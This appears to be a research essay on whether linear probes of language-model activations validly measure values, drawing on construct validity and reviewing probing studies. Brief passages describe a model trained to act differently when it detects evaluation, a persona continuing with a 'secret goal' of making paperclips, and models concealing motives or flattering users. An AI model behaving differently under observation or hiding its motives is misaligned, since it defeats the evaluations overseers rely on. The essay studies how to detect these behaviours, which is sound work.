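Herrmann and Levinstein set a higher standard because they are looking for beliefs. With people, a researcher can offer a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true and see which bet they take. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and may not care about it, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside for a representation that meets four requirements, each to some degree:

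- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right about statements whose truth the model should know.
- Coherence: the readings respect logic and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased.
- Uniformity: the same decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces text.

These requirements need some adapting before they apply to values. Accuracy has no direct counterpart, because no outside fact makes a preference correct. The nearest equivalent is whether the reading agrees with the model's choices.

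A probe that gives each option one number always produces a consistent ranking, even if the model itself prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The consistency of the ranking is therefore no evidence that the model's preferences are consistent. Stability under rephrasing is a more useful test of coherence, because a probe can fail it.

Uniformity would mean that the direction that tracks benevolence in conversations about family also tracks it in medical advice and computer code. The evidence on truth is not encouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the truth direction differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way no single probe would capture. A model could also track a value piecemeal.

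Whether a model uses what a probe reads is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief on behavior depends on the model's goals. True beliefs are useful both for informing people and for deceiving them. Values are hard to test because their effect depends on the model's beliefs. A benevolent model with a false belief about a drug may give dangerous advice, so a change in conduct may be hard to trace to a change in values.

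Herrmann and Levinstein apply their requirements to beliefs at a single time and leave open how stable beliefs must be. This gap is more serious for values, because a belief can reasonably change with each new fact, but a preference that changed with every prompt would hardly count as a value.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use the term "construct" for an attribute that has no single adequate observable criterion. They describe a construct much like a disposition, saying that people who have it "will, in situation X, act in manner Y (with a stated probability)".

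In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. It is not enough to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because other traits, such as academic ambition, could also explain it. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this whole pattern, but ambition would not. They call the system of laws that links a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network.

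A company could state in advance that a benevolence probe's readings should rise when the assistant volunteers a warning that a user needs, and should not rise merely because a reply is polite or long.

This method gives a range for how much of the variation in a test's scores is relevant to the trait it is meant to measure. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, about 36% of the variation is probably relevant. The relevant share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative because the test and the task may share something irrelevant.

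Two warnings about psychological tests also apply to value probes. First, scores that match a group label too closely are suspicious. An intelligence test item that correlates at 0.95 with age probably measures age, and a benevolence probe that perfectly separates prompted from unprompted replies may be detecting the prompt. Second, if a temporary influence moves scores over a wide range, the scores are a poor guide to typical behavior. Telling people to make themselves look good to an employer can shift their test scores this way, and a system prompt can have the same effect on a language model.

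A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. People first accepted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot or cold, and later trusted them over their own senses because the readings fitted a much wider set of laws. People could in principle come to trust a value probe in the same way, and a reading might then outweigh a single instance of good behavior. The probe would first need a comparable record, which even psychological tests often lack. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

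| Claim | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | Cronbach and Meehl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Covered by information | Covered by accuracy | Not a separate question |
| Specificity | Partly, by checking other properties | Partly, by coherence and uniformity | Covered by predicted correlations and their absence |
| Ownership | Not covered | Partly, as the target is the model's own belief | Assumed, as the test-taker has the trait |
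| Use | Covered | Covered | Not required |
| Forecasting | Only within one task | Partly, across subjects at one time | Covered |

### Masks and finks

The simplest analysis defines a disposition by a conditional. For example, a substance is poisonous if it would kill whoever swallowed it. Philosophers have found exceptions. A poison is still a poison when the victim has an antidote, which masks the disposition just as packing masks a glass's fragility. *Teleological Dispositions* credits the antidote example to Alexander Bird. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a "fink", a device that makes a dead electrical wire live whenever something is about to touch it, so anyone who tests the wire will find it live even though it is dead the rest of the time.

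A language model disposed to be candid may withhold a fact because the system prompt marks it as confidential. A low reading from an honesty probe on that reply would not show that the model lacks this disposition.

An experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), which Marks and colleagues describe, resembles the fink. Hua's team trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. If honesty worked the same way, the model would be honest in every test, and high readings taken during tests would be correct but misleading about how honest it is the rest of the time.

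Choi and Gundersen reject this description of masks. They hold that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. In their view, the assistant with the confidentiality prompt is not candid. *Teleological Dispositions* objects that this makes it hard to explain why so many people have the opposite intuition. The disagreement matters little in practice if a claim about a model states its conditions, since both sides can accept that the assistant is candid except where the operator forbids it.

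A researcher can also blame any failed prediction on a mask. "It would break under normal conditions" is empty if "normal" means only that nothing stops it from breaking. Cronbach and Meehl say that someone whose predictions fail repeatedly cannot keep claiming that the test measures the construct. A researcher who blames a low reading on a mask should therefore be able to identify the mask, remove it and obtain a higher reading.

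### One reading and many situations

A disposition is a pattern across possible events, and a reading is only one event. In a proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Manley and Wasserman say that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the characteristic way in a suitable proportion of possible cases, where each case is specified in every detail that matters.

Suppose one assistant would be honest in 95% of the relevant cases and another in 60%. One honest reply favours the first assistant by about 1.6 to 1. Twenty honest replies in twenty independently chosen cases favour it by nearly 10,000 to 1. Running the same prompt twenty times would distinguish them much less reliably, since both might be honest in that case. The same arithmetic applies to high and low readings, except that the probe adds its own errors.

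The proposal is hard to apply in practice because there are infinitely many possible cases and philosophers have no agreed way to weigh them. A company has to choose the weights itself. If it samples ordinary conversations, it will include few in which a lie would be useful, and those are often the cases people worry about.

### The model or the character it plays

Researchers disagree about whose traits a probe measures in a language model, whereas Cronbach and Meehl could assume that the traits belonged to the person filling in the questionnaire.

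Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author. In their view, initial training on text teaches the model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is questionable to attribute goals or values to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as people do with characters in novels. They report that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant's traits as for those of other characters. A sycophancy probe could therefore be measuring sycophancy in the Assistant, the user or a character in a pasted story.

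Beckmann and Butlin survey other views of what the subject is. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the subject, partly because it is an abstract function and partly because its behavior differs wildly between contexts. One alternative is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Jonathan Birch denies that even this persists, because little more than the transcript connects one step of computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention passes on far more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, and each link carries 128 numbers. They consider the virtual instance a strong candidate, along with two views that identify the subject partly by its persona. A disposition would have to cover the ways a single conversation could continue if the subject is confined to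 that conversation, but if the subject is a persona that the model enacts in many conversations, it would have to cover all of them.

A more cautious position leaves open what really has a mind. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) holds that characters can at least be understood as having minds, so it may be useful to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires. A company could use the word "values" in this sense and still test whether its forecasts come true.

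Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has goals apart from its characters. On one view, the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. On another, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims beyond simulating it well. Dumas suggests a position in between, in which the model runs the Assistant but the Assistant also has some influence over the model. The answer may also change over time. A commenter on *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong asks whether models will remain persona-like as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results.

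The persona's tendencies are arguably the ones that matter in use, since customers deal with the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues regard its traits as a key determinant of how the product behaves. This is a good reason to state claims about values for the Assistant under particular prompts, without waiting for agreement about the underlying model. The argument is weaker where the persona can change. A probe fitted to the default assistant may fail for another character, as happened with a sadistic persona in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. And if the shoggoth picture is right, and the underlying model has its own goals behind the persona, accurate readings of the Assistant's values could still miss the goals that matter most.

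Marks and colleagues also show that a few words can bring out a different character. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AI in fiction. They find it extremely implausible that its training as an assistant rewarded this goal. A probe for concealment should give a high reading there, and that reading would be correct about the character. How much that should worry a customer depends on how easily ordinary use brings out the same character, which the reading doesn't measure.

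## Tests on new text: the value or only its words

Researchers usually test a probe on texts held out of its training. A linear probe usually has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of its training texts, even a random one, so only success on new texts shows that it found a pattern that extends beyond its examples. For instance, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained moral probes with 2,049 adjustable numbers on 64 texts each.

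AUROC, a common measure of success, is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the trait gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC on held-out texts is good evidence for availability, the claim that a linear formula can recover the label. It is much weaker evidence for specificity, because the held-out texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and share their quirks.

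### A perfect score from the wrong feature

Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks benevolence and the second tracks warm wording. In the training set, benevolent texts always have warm wording, with activations of (1, 3), and the other texts have neither, with activations of (-1, -3). The difference in means is (2, 6), which gives these readings:

| Text | Activation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
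| Benevolent, warm wording | (1, 3) | 20 |
| Not benevolent, warm wording | (-1, 3) | 16 |
| Benevolent, blunt wording | (1, -3) | -16 |
| Neither | (-1, -3) | -20 |

On held-out texts like the training texts, this probe has an AUROC of 1. But a text with only the wording gets a reading of 16, nearly as high as the 20 for a benevolent text with the same wording, and a blunt but benevolent text gets -16. If the probe were trained on equal numbers of all four kinds of text, the averages would be (1, 0) and (-1, 0), their difference would be (2, 0), and wording would no longer affect the reading.

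A test set that included the mixed texts would expose this probe, but it would miss a milder case that *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) describes. Suppose the trait adds 1 to the reading and the style adds 0.8. Texts with both then read 1.8, those with only the trait 1, those with only the style 0.8, and those with neither 0. Every text with the trait still outranks every text without it, so the AUROC is 1 on all four kinds. Yet changing the style alone moves the reading 80% as far as changing the trait does. To detect this, a researcher has to edit the style while keeping the trait fixed and measure how far the reading moves.

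Klein ran such edits on probes for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One group of probes was trained to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Among the Qwen probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, rewriting only the comments about food moved the "service" reading by 54 to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Other probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses' almost perfectly, but changing the person's gender still moved their readings by 9 to 42% of the gap between the two jobs. Probes with a higher AUROC were not reliably less sensitive to the confound, and the rank correlation between AUROC and that sensitivity ranged from -0.61 to 0.38 across the settings.

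The training data caused most of the problem. Writers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative Amazon reviews, but when Klein selected training reviews in which self-reference correlated with negative opinions, the probes learned to use self-reference. With uncorrelated training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. Choosing probes by how well they handled texts where the target and the confound disagreed also helped. For gender in Qwen, this reduced the average shift from 22% to 13% of the gap. The shift fell to 3% when the candidates included probes fitted after removing the gender component from the activations, and AUROC dropped by only 0.002. These methods work only for confounds that someone has already identified and labelled.

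### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned about a different problem. A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, so its success may reflect the probe more than the activations. They studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might always count as a verb. Grammar is no help with this control task, so a probe can only succeed by memorising words. They defined

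selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored almost the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, possibly because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

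A control task needs something that recurs, because otherwise the probe would have nothing to memorise. For probes of whole texts or reasoning steps, the recurring feature may be a topic or position instead of a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate activations leading to success on a task from those leading to failure. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could have done well just by recognising the position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B. A researcher could test a benevolence probe the same way, by shuffling its labels among texts on the same topic. If the probe only recognised topics, it would do just as well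 when trained on the shuffled labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the original control tasks hardly resemble language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomised model, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

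A more serious limitation of selectivity for value probes is that a probe can score high on it by measuring style. Random labels have no connection to style, so the probe with weights (2, 6), which mostly measures warm wording, would fail on them and succeed on the real labels. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property, but here it could reflect the wording instead.

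### Word counts and text encoders

Another check is to train a classifier on the same labels, using word counts instead of the model's activations. If it predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is little evidence about the model.

Word counts alone can provide a strong baseline for a probe. Lee and Kondor fitted a classifier to weighted counts of words and word pairs, and it detected toxic messages and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. Such texts contain slurs and stock phrases. The classifier did less well on sentiment, where "not bad" is praise. It also needs a fair amount of training data. For toxicity, its AUROC was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled messages but 0.836 with 500, so a probe can look better than it is if the baseline is trained on fewer examples than the probe.

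Braun describes how this went wrong in research on whether a model had seen a text during training. Several standard test sets took the seen texts from before a certain date and the unseen texts from after it. A classifier with no access to the model could score well from differences in topic and style. A probe by Liu and colleagues scored 69.8 out of 100 on one of these sets, where chance is 50. When both groups of texts came from the same dataset and did not differ in date, the same method scored 54.0 and 51.9. The second test used other models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests much of the original score came from differences between older and newer texts.

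A stronger baseline is a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector, usually for search or for comparing meanings. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 60.45% of the requests. Two classifiers based on words and word sequences, and a third based on the text encoder E5, got all three right for between 35.91% and 38.64%. Such a margin is good evidence that a probe has found more than vocabulary, although the extra information may still be about the text. Text encoders are also a useful baseline for probes of a model's own preferences.

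A probe can always use word-based shortcuts, at least in the early layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe in these layers can identify the input token from its activation with high accuracy.

### Ten values in six models

The BACH-V study by Zhang and colleagues tested value probes on several kinds of new text. It covered patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families.

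For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 relevant and 400 irrelevant sentences. A language model then explained its understanding of each sentence in up to 80 words. GPT-4o rated every word in these explanations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value, and each token inherited its word's rating. In the printed example for patriotism, GPT-4o rated "patriotism" 6, "nation" 4 and "loyalty" 3.

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each value at every layer on 90% of the descriptions, using the output of the layer's MLP. Each probe predicted a rating for each token, and they set negative predictions to zero. To score a whole description or story, they averaged the predictions over its tokens. They kept the layer where predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's ratings on the remaining descriptions. The correlation peaked in the middle layers of most models.

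The researchers arranged the scores in a matrix with a row for each probe and a column for each value's texts. If the courage probe responded to any talk of values, it would score as high on texts about equality as on texts about courage. They filled in this matrix for three kinds of text:

- the held-out descriptions, 80 per value
- 80 to 170 narratives of events per value, from GPT-4o, Wikipedia, Quora and CNN
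- texts in which the model reasoned about the values involved in a situation

Matched pairs scored higher than mismatched ones for all three kinds and in all six models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the narratives for relevance, and their ratings agreed well with the probes' averages. The first test is the weakest of the three because the researchers had used the same 80 descriptions to choose the layers. The transfer to narratives is more impressive because a story about children deciphering an old diary is very different from a definition of curiosity.

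A probe for one value must also be tested on text about other values, because probes trained against neutral text can overlap considerably. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, by comparing moral sentences with neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts trained the same way. A "care" probe therefore responds partly to moral content in general, and may give a higher reading on a text about loyalty than on neutral text.

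The BACH-V matrix shows that the probes are not interchangeable, but it leaves open how much they depend on words. GPT-4o had to use the value's name in every relevant sentence, so the name alone would separate these from irrelevant sentences like the printed example, in which children play beside a pond at sunset. Some of the stories also name the value they test, as in one about a scientist whose work was sustained "not by courage" but by ego. For the reasoning texts, the researchers told the model to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value", which encourages it to name values too. Building the same matrix with a word count or text encoder would show how much of the pattern depends on the models' activations.

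### About a value or in favour of it

Even if the BACH-V probes ignored vocabulary completely, their labels would limit what they measure. GPT-4o's instructions were to rate each word by "how much you think about" the value when reading it. Three sentences show the consequence:

- Courage carried her through the trial.
- What looked like courage was only vanity.
- Courage is an overrated virtue.

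One of the three texts has a character who shows courage, another has a character who lacks it, and the third disparages it. All three make a reader think about courage, so an accurate probe should give them all a high reading. A model could write any of them on request. The probe is trained on labels for whether a value is relevant to a text, and nothing in that training indicates whether the model endorses the value.

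Some of the study's own examples support this. Steering the model toward a value made it more likely to say that a story about the opposite was related to that value. When the researchers asked Qwen3 8B whether the story of the egotistical scientist was related to courage, it answered no. When they steered it along the probed direction for courage, it answered yes, because the story contrasts courage with ego. In another story, a reviewer praises a mediocre book to get early access to new releases. Steering along the direction for integrity changed the answer from no to yes, and the model explained that the review could compromise integrity.

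Zhang and colleagues present their results as evidence of "genuine value understanding". The transfer to narratives supports the view that the models recognise these concepts, but it does not show that they hold the values.

When researchers run a probe on a conversation, they can easily move from saying that the model recognises a value to saying that it holds it. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three datasets of texts that annotators had labelled for Schwartz's ten values. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84, a fair result for such subjective labels. The researchers then had an assistant talk to a simulated user for ten turns. After each turn, they ran the conversation through the assistant model again, read the probe at the last token and subtracted one value's reading from that of an opposing value. They call the difference the model's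 relative alignment.

When neither the assistant nor the simulated user had instructions, the readings favoured universalism over power. When only the simulated user was instructed to promote power, the readings favoured power on average. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the assistant tends to follow the user's pull. That may be right, but the activation at the last token also contains information from the user's messages, so a probe for texts about power may respond to the user's arguments even when the assistant disagrees with them. One way to check would be to write replies in which the assistant firmly rejects the user's view and see whether the readings follow the assistant or the user.

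Better labels can narrow the gap. Jin's team used rewritten texts in which characters act on the opposite value, so a probe has to distinguish support for a value from opposition to it. Han and colleagues used labels that at least concern the model's own responses, although those responses depend partly on what users ask.

### Steering decisions and interpretations

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the probed directions affect what the models do. They steered a model towards or away from a value while it read a text, then measured how likely it was to label the text relevant to the value, or which of two actions it chose in a short scenario.

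For stories and decisions, positive steering raised the average probability of the value-related answer from around 50%, and negative steering lowered it, as expected. For the abstract descriptions, the average stayed near 50% at every steering strength. The researchers suggest that abstract values work as "stable representational anchors", which resist steering but still affect concrete judgments.

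The choice of texts could produce the same asymmetry. The models were already nearly certain whether each description was relevant, whereas the researchers left out the stories and scenarios on which a model was that certain. If steering multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 2.7, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 99.9% rises only to 99.96%. Zhang's team mention a similar possibility, that the descriptions lie in "safe regions" where steering has hardly any effect. Ambiguous descriptions would be a fairer test.

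Of the study's results, the shift in decisions comes closest to measuring behaviour. In one scenario, an exhausted person has promised to go hiking with a friend. Llama 3 8B normally chose to keep the promise, but it chose to reschedule when steered towards "rest". However, the scenario template always made the value-related action option A, as it is in all ten printed scenarios, so a direction that made the model favour the letter A would shift the results in the same way. The chosen letter also doesn't reliably match what the model recommends. In a scenario about a free dessert, Llama picked the letter for declining it and then argued for accepting it. Swapping the letters, or steering with another value's direction, would help to distinguish an effect of the value from a preference for the letter A.

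If the effect survives such checks, steering may still work by priming a topic such as rest, which makes the restful option more prominent and so more likely to be chosen. The experiment also does not show whether the model uses the direction without steering. It steered with directions found by probing, but *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi, 2026) found that for truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe direction was not the best steering direction in any of the three models studied.

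### Emotion without emotion words

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested whether probes depend on telltale vocabulary, using emotions instead of values. Earlier studies of emotion in language models had used sentences like "I was devastated", so their probes might have been detecting the word rather than the emotion. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion only through the situation. In one, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a man's photo stands next to a small urn. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three subject areas, with 96 neutral scenes for comparison. Keeman tested two sizes of Llama and one of Gemma, each before and after training as an assistant.

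Probes distinguished emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.999 in all six models. The emotional scenes were more vivid than the neutral ones, so Keeman also wrote 24 neutral scenes with just as much sensory detail. One of the probes classified all 24 correctly, so vivid writing does not explain the result. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes.

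Naming the emotion was harder. With emotion words in the text, probes that chose among the eight emotions had AUROCs of 0.999 or above. Without them, the figure fell to between 0.933 and 0.989, and the smallest models lost the most. The gap widened when a probe had to generalise from one kind of text to the other:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with emotion words | Scenes without them | 0.809 to 0.943 |
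| Scenes without emotion words | Texts with them | 0.924 to 0.961 |

In every model, the probe trained on scenes without emotion words transferred better. If values behave similarly, a benevolence probe should be trained on descriptions of people's actions, and the word "kind" should appear only in the test.

Keeman's results make it unlikely that the probes only detect emotion words, but other words can also indicate an emotion. "Urn" is not an emotion word, yet it is strong evidence of grief. The word-based baseline used a fixed list of about 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions, whereas a classifier trained on the scenes could have learned words like "urn". The probes that separated emotional from neutral scenes reached their top score in the first 9 to 38% of the layers, and individual words are easiest to read in early layers. A single author wrote all the scenes, and no panel of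 readers confirmed them, so the author's habits of style could have helped the probes.

Even success on such scenes would show only that a model recognises a widow's grief in a description of her kitchen. Keeman does not claim that the model experiences grief.

### Warm user or warm assistant

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied whether language models form something like first impressions of their users. They used a theory from social psychology in which people judge others mainly by two traits, warmth (whether their intentions are friendly) and competence (whether they can carry out those intentions).

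Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Each user was described with one of 131 words for high or low warmth, one of 104 words for high or low competence, or one of each. Each model wrote 274,830 messages. Human annotators compared pairs of messages, and their judgments mostly matched the intended traits, with an agreement of 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes then learned to predict the traits from each model's activations.

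The best probes reached F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, of about 75 to 90 out of 100 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence. They beat word counts at most layers. Word counts did nearly 20% better on warmth than on competence, so a high score is less remarkable for a warmth probe than for a competence probe. The probes also recovered the traits more reliably than the models' own answers did. When asked "What is your impression of me?" after a message, the models gave the intended answer only 48 to 57% of the time, because they nearly always gave the flattering one.

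Deas and McKeown then ran the probes on 2,000 real opening messages. Messages with higher readings for either trait got better replies, as rated by a larger model. Their statistical model predicted between half and two thirds fewer hedging terms in replies at the highest competence reading than at the lowest. The readings therefore help predict how an assistant will respond. But this may be partly because a confused question is hard to answer well, whatever the model's impression of its author. The analysis adjusted only for the length of the message and the reply.

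The probes also gave lower readings to tweets in African American Language, especially for competence, and did the same when pairs of texts had matching content in the two varieties of English. The models may associate the dialect with incompetence, as other research has found. The probes may also have learned to read informal spelling as incompetence, because the training messages the models wrote for "unintelligent" users included lines like "i dont no alot bout computors". These explanations are hard to separate because the models' own associations produced the training messages. Under either explanation, a product that adjusted its answers to this reading could treat some users worse because of how they write.

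If a dashboard labeled this probe's reading "warmth", a manager could mistake it for a measure of the assistant's warmth. When a customer was rude and the assistant stayed kind, the reading on the customer's message would correctly be low, and that manager would conclude that the assistant had been cold.

### When a probe fails

If a probe does no better than chance on new text, that is only weak evidence that the value is absent from the activations, because they may encode it in a form that no linear probe can detect. Suppose two entries of the activation have the same sign for benevolent texts, (1, 1) or (-1, -1), and opposite signs for other texts, (1, -1) or (-1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. No linear probe can classify more than three of these four points correctly, but the product of the two entries is 1 for every benevolent text and -1 for every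 other text.

The result also depends on the layer probed and the amount of data. The BACH-V probes got worse in the deeper layers of most models, so a researcher who probed only those layers might have concluded that the values were barely represented. Keeman ran 48 tests of whether scenes with the same emotion have similar activations even when their subjects differ, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the tests used so few scenes that they had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed.

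A probe's failure on one value is more informative when the same method succeeds on comparable values. If probes recover nine values from a model's activations but not a tenth, with equally good labels and the same number of texts, the tenth is probably less accessible to a linear probe in those activations. If probes on other layers and a small nonlinear probe also fail, the case that the model lacks a representation of that value is stronger. But a model can work out what a kind act would be only when a situation calls for one, and texts that merely describe kindness may never prompt it to do so.

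## Comparing the reading with what the model says

Instead of reading a model's activations, a researcher can simply ask the model. If the answer agrees with the probe, each supports the other to some extent, because a quirk in the probe's training texts would be unlikely to show up in the model's answers too. Disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant recommends its developer's product and a "self-interest" probe gives a high reading, but the assistant, when asked, says that it considered only the customer's needs. There are three possible explanations:

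- Concealment: the model represents the motive and leaves it out of its answer.
- Misreading: the probe is wrong, perhaps because it responds to any talk of buying and selling.
- Different quantities: the probe measures how promotional the reply sounds, while the answer reflects what assistants usually say about themselves.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the probe is misreading, it should also make errors where researchers know the right answer, such as on a story that states a character's motive. If the model is concealing something, the probe's reading should predict the model's later behavior better than the model's answer does. If the reading and the answer measure different quantities, some edits to the text should change one but not the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the related point that truth probes can fail even when the truth is still linearly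 recoverable from the activations. To establish what a probe measures, researchers need test cases in which the properties it might be measuring would give different readings.

### Factual questions

When a question is factual, researchers can check whether the probe and the model's answer are correct. Early studies found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers concluded that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this claim using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions. In one example, a model answered yes to "Is Sting a police officer?" while the probe favoured no.

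Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model by how confident each was. In some cases, which they call confabulation, the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. Other disagreements arose because the probe did better on some questions and the model on others. Only cases where both were confident and the probe was right fit the idea of a model that "knows" the truth and says something else. Cases where both were confident but disagreed were rare on two of the three question sets. They were more common on the third, but so were errors by the probe. On that set, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 71.0% for the probe. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed this result substantially.

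The probes also had an advantage unrelated to honesty, because they had learned from many labelled examples while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its accuracy was 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe's on two sets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

The size of the gap may also depend on how researchers define the model's answer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a difference in means between correct and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions and used this direction to choose answers to new questions. On school science questions with Gemma 2 2B, this method was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for picking the answer whose text the model assigned the highest probability. The researchers concluded that the model's activations contained more information about correctness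 than the model used in its output.

The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the answer's length and wording, so comparing the reading with that probability may understate how well the model would do if it saw all the options and had to pick a letter. The reading's advantage was largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where a direction fitted to that set gained between 38.1 and 51.8 percentage points across five models. A model can assign a high probability to a common misconception even if it could recognise it as false. The direction fitted to science questions did not carry over to TruthfulQA, so it does not seem to track correctness in general.

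Activations helped less in two other recent studies. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to an error detector that already used information from the output, which raised its AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596, depending on the model and task. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over predictions from the prompt alone. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which the model need not represent, whereas the model itself determines whether it refuses. A value that guides the model's choices would resemble refusal in this respect, so it would have to affect the activations, though a linear probe might not detect it.

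Activations can contain usable information that a direct question doesn't elicit. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that, in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, linear probes often estimated economic statistics better than the models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. In one version, the probe had seen no labelled examples of the statistic it was estimating, so its advantage did not come only from learning the right answers. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model is withholding the information, since nothing suggests that a model has a reason to hide regional statistics.

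### Motives in a whistleblower

Wu and Shi tested for concealment with a story that has no single right answer. Dr Bauer, a physician, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Depending on the version, Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Google's open model Gemma 4 12B rated 12 statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, three each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

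When Bauer reported the fraud, the model's ratings for concern were 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than those of people who read the same story. In all four versions, its ratings for intent to harm were 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people's. The model may not internally represent the whistleblower as malicious, or it may do so but have learned in training not to rate a whistleblower that way.

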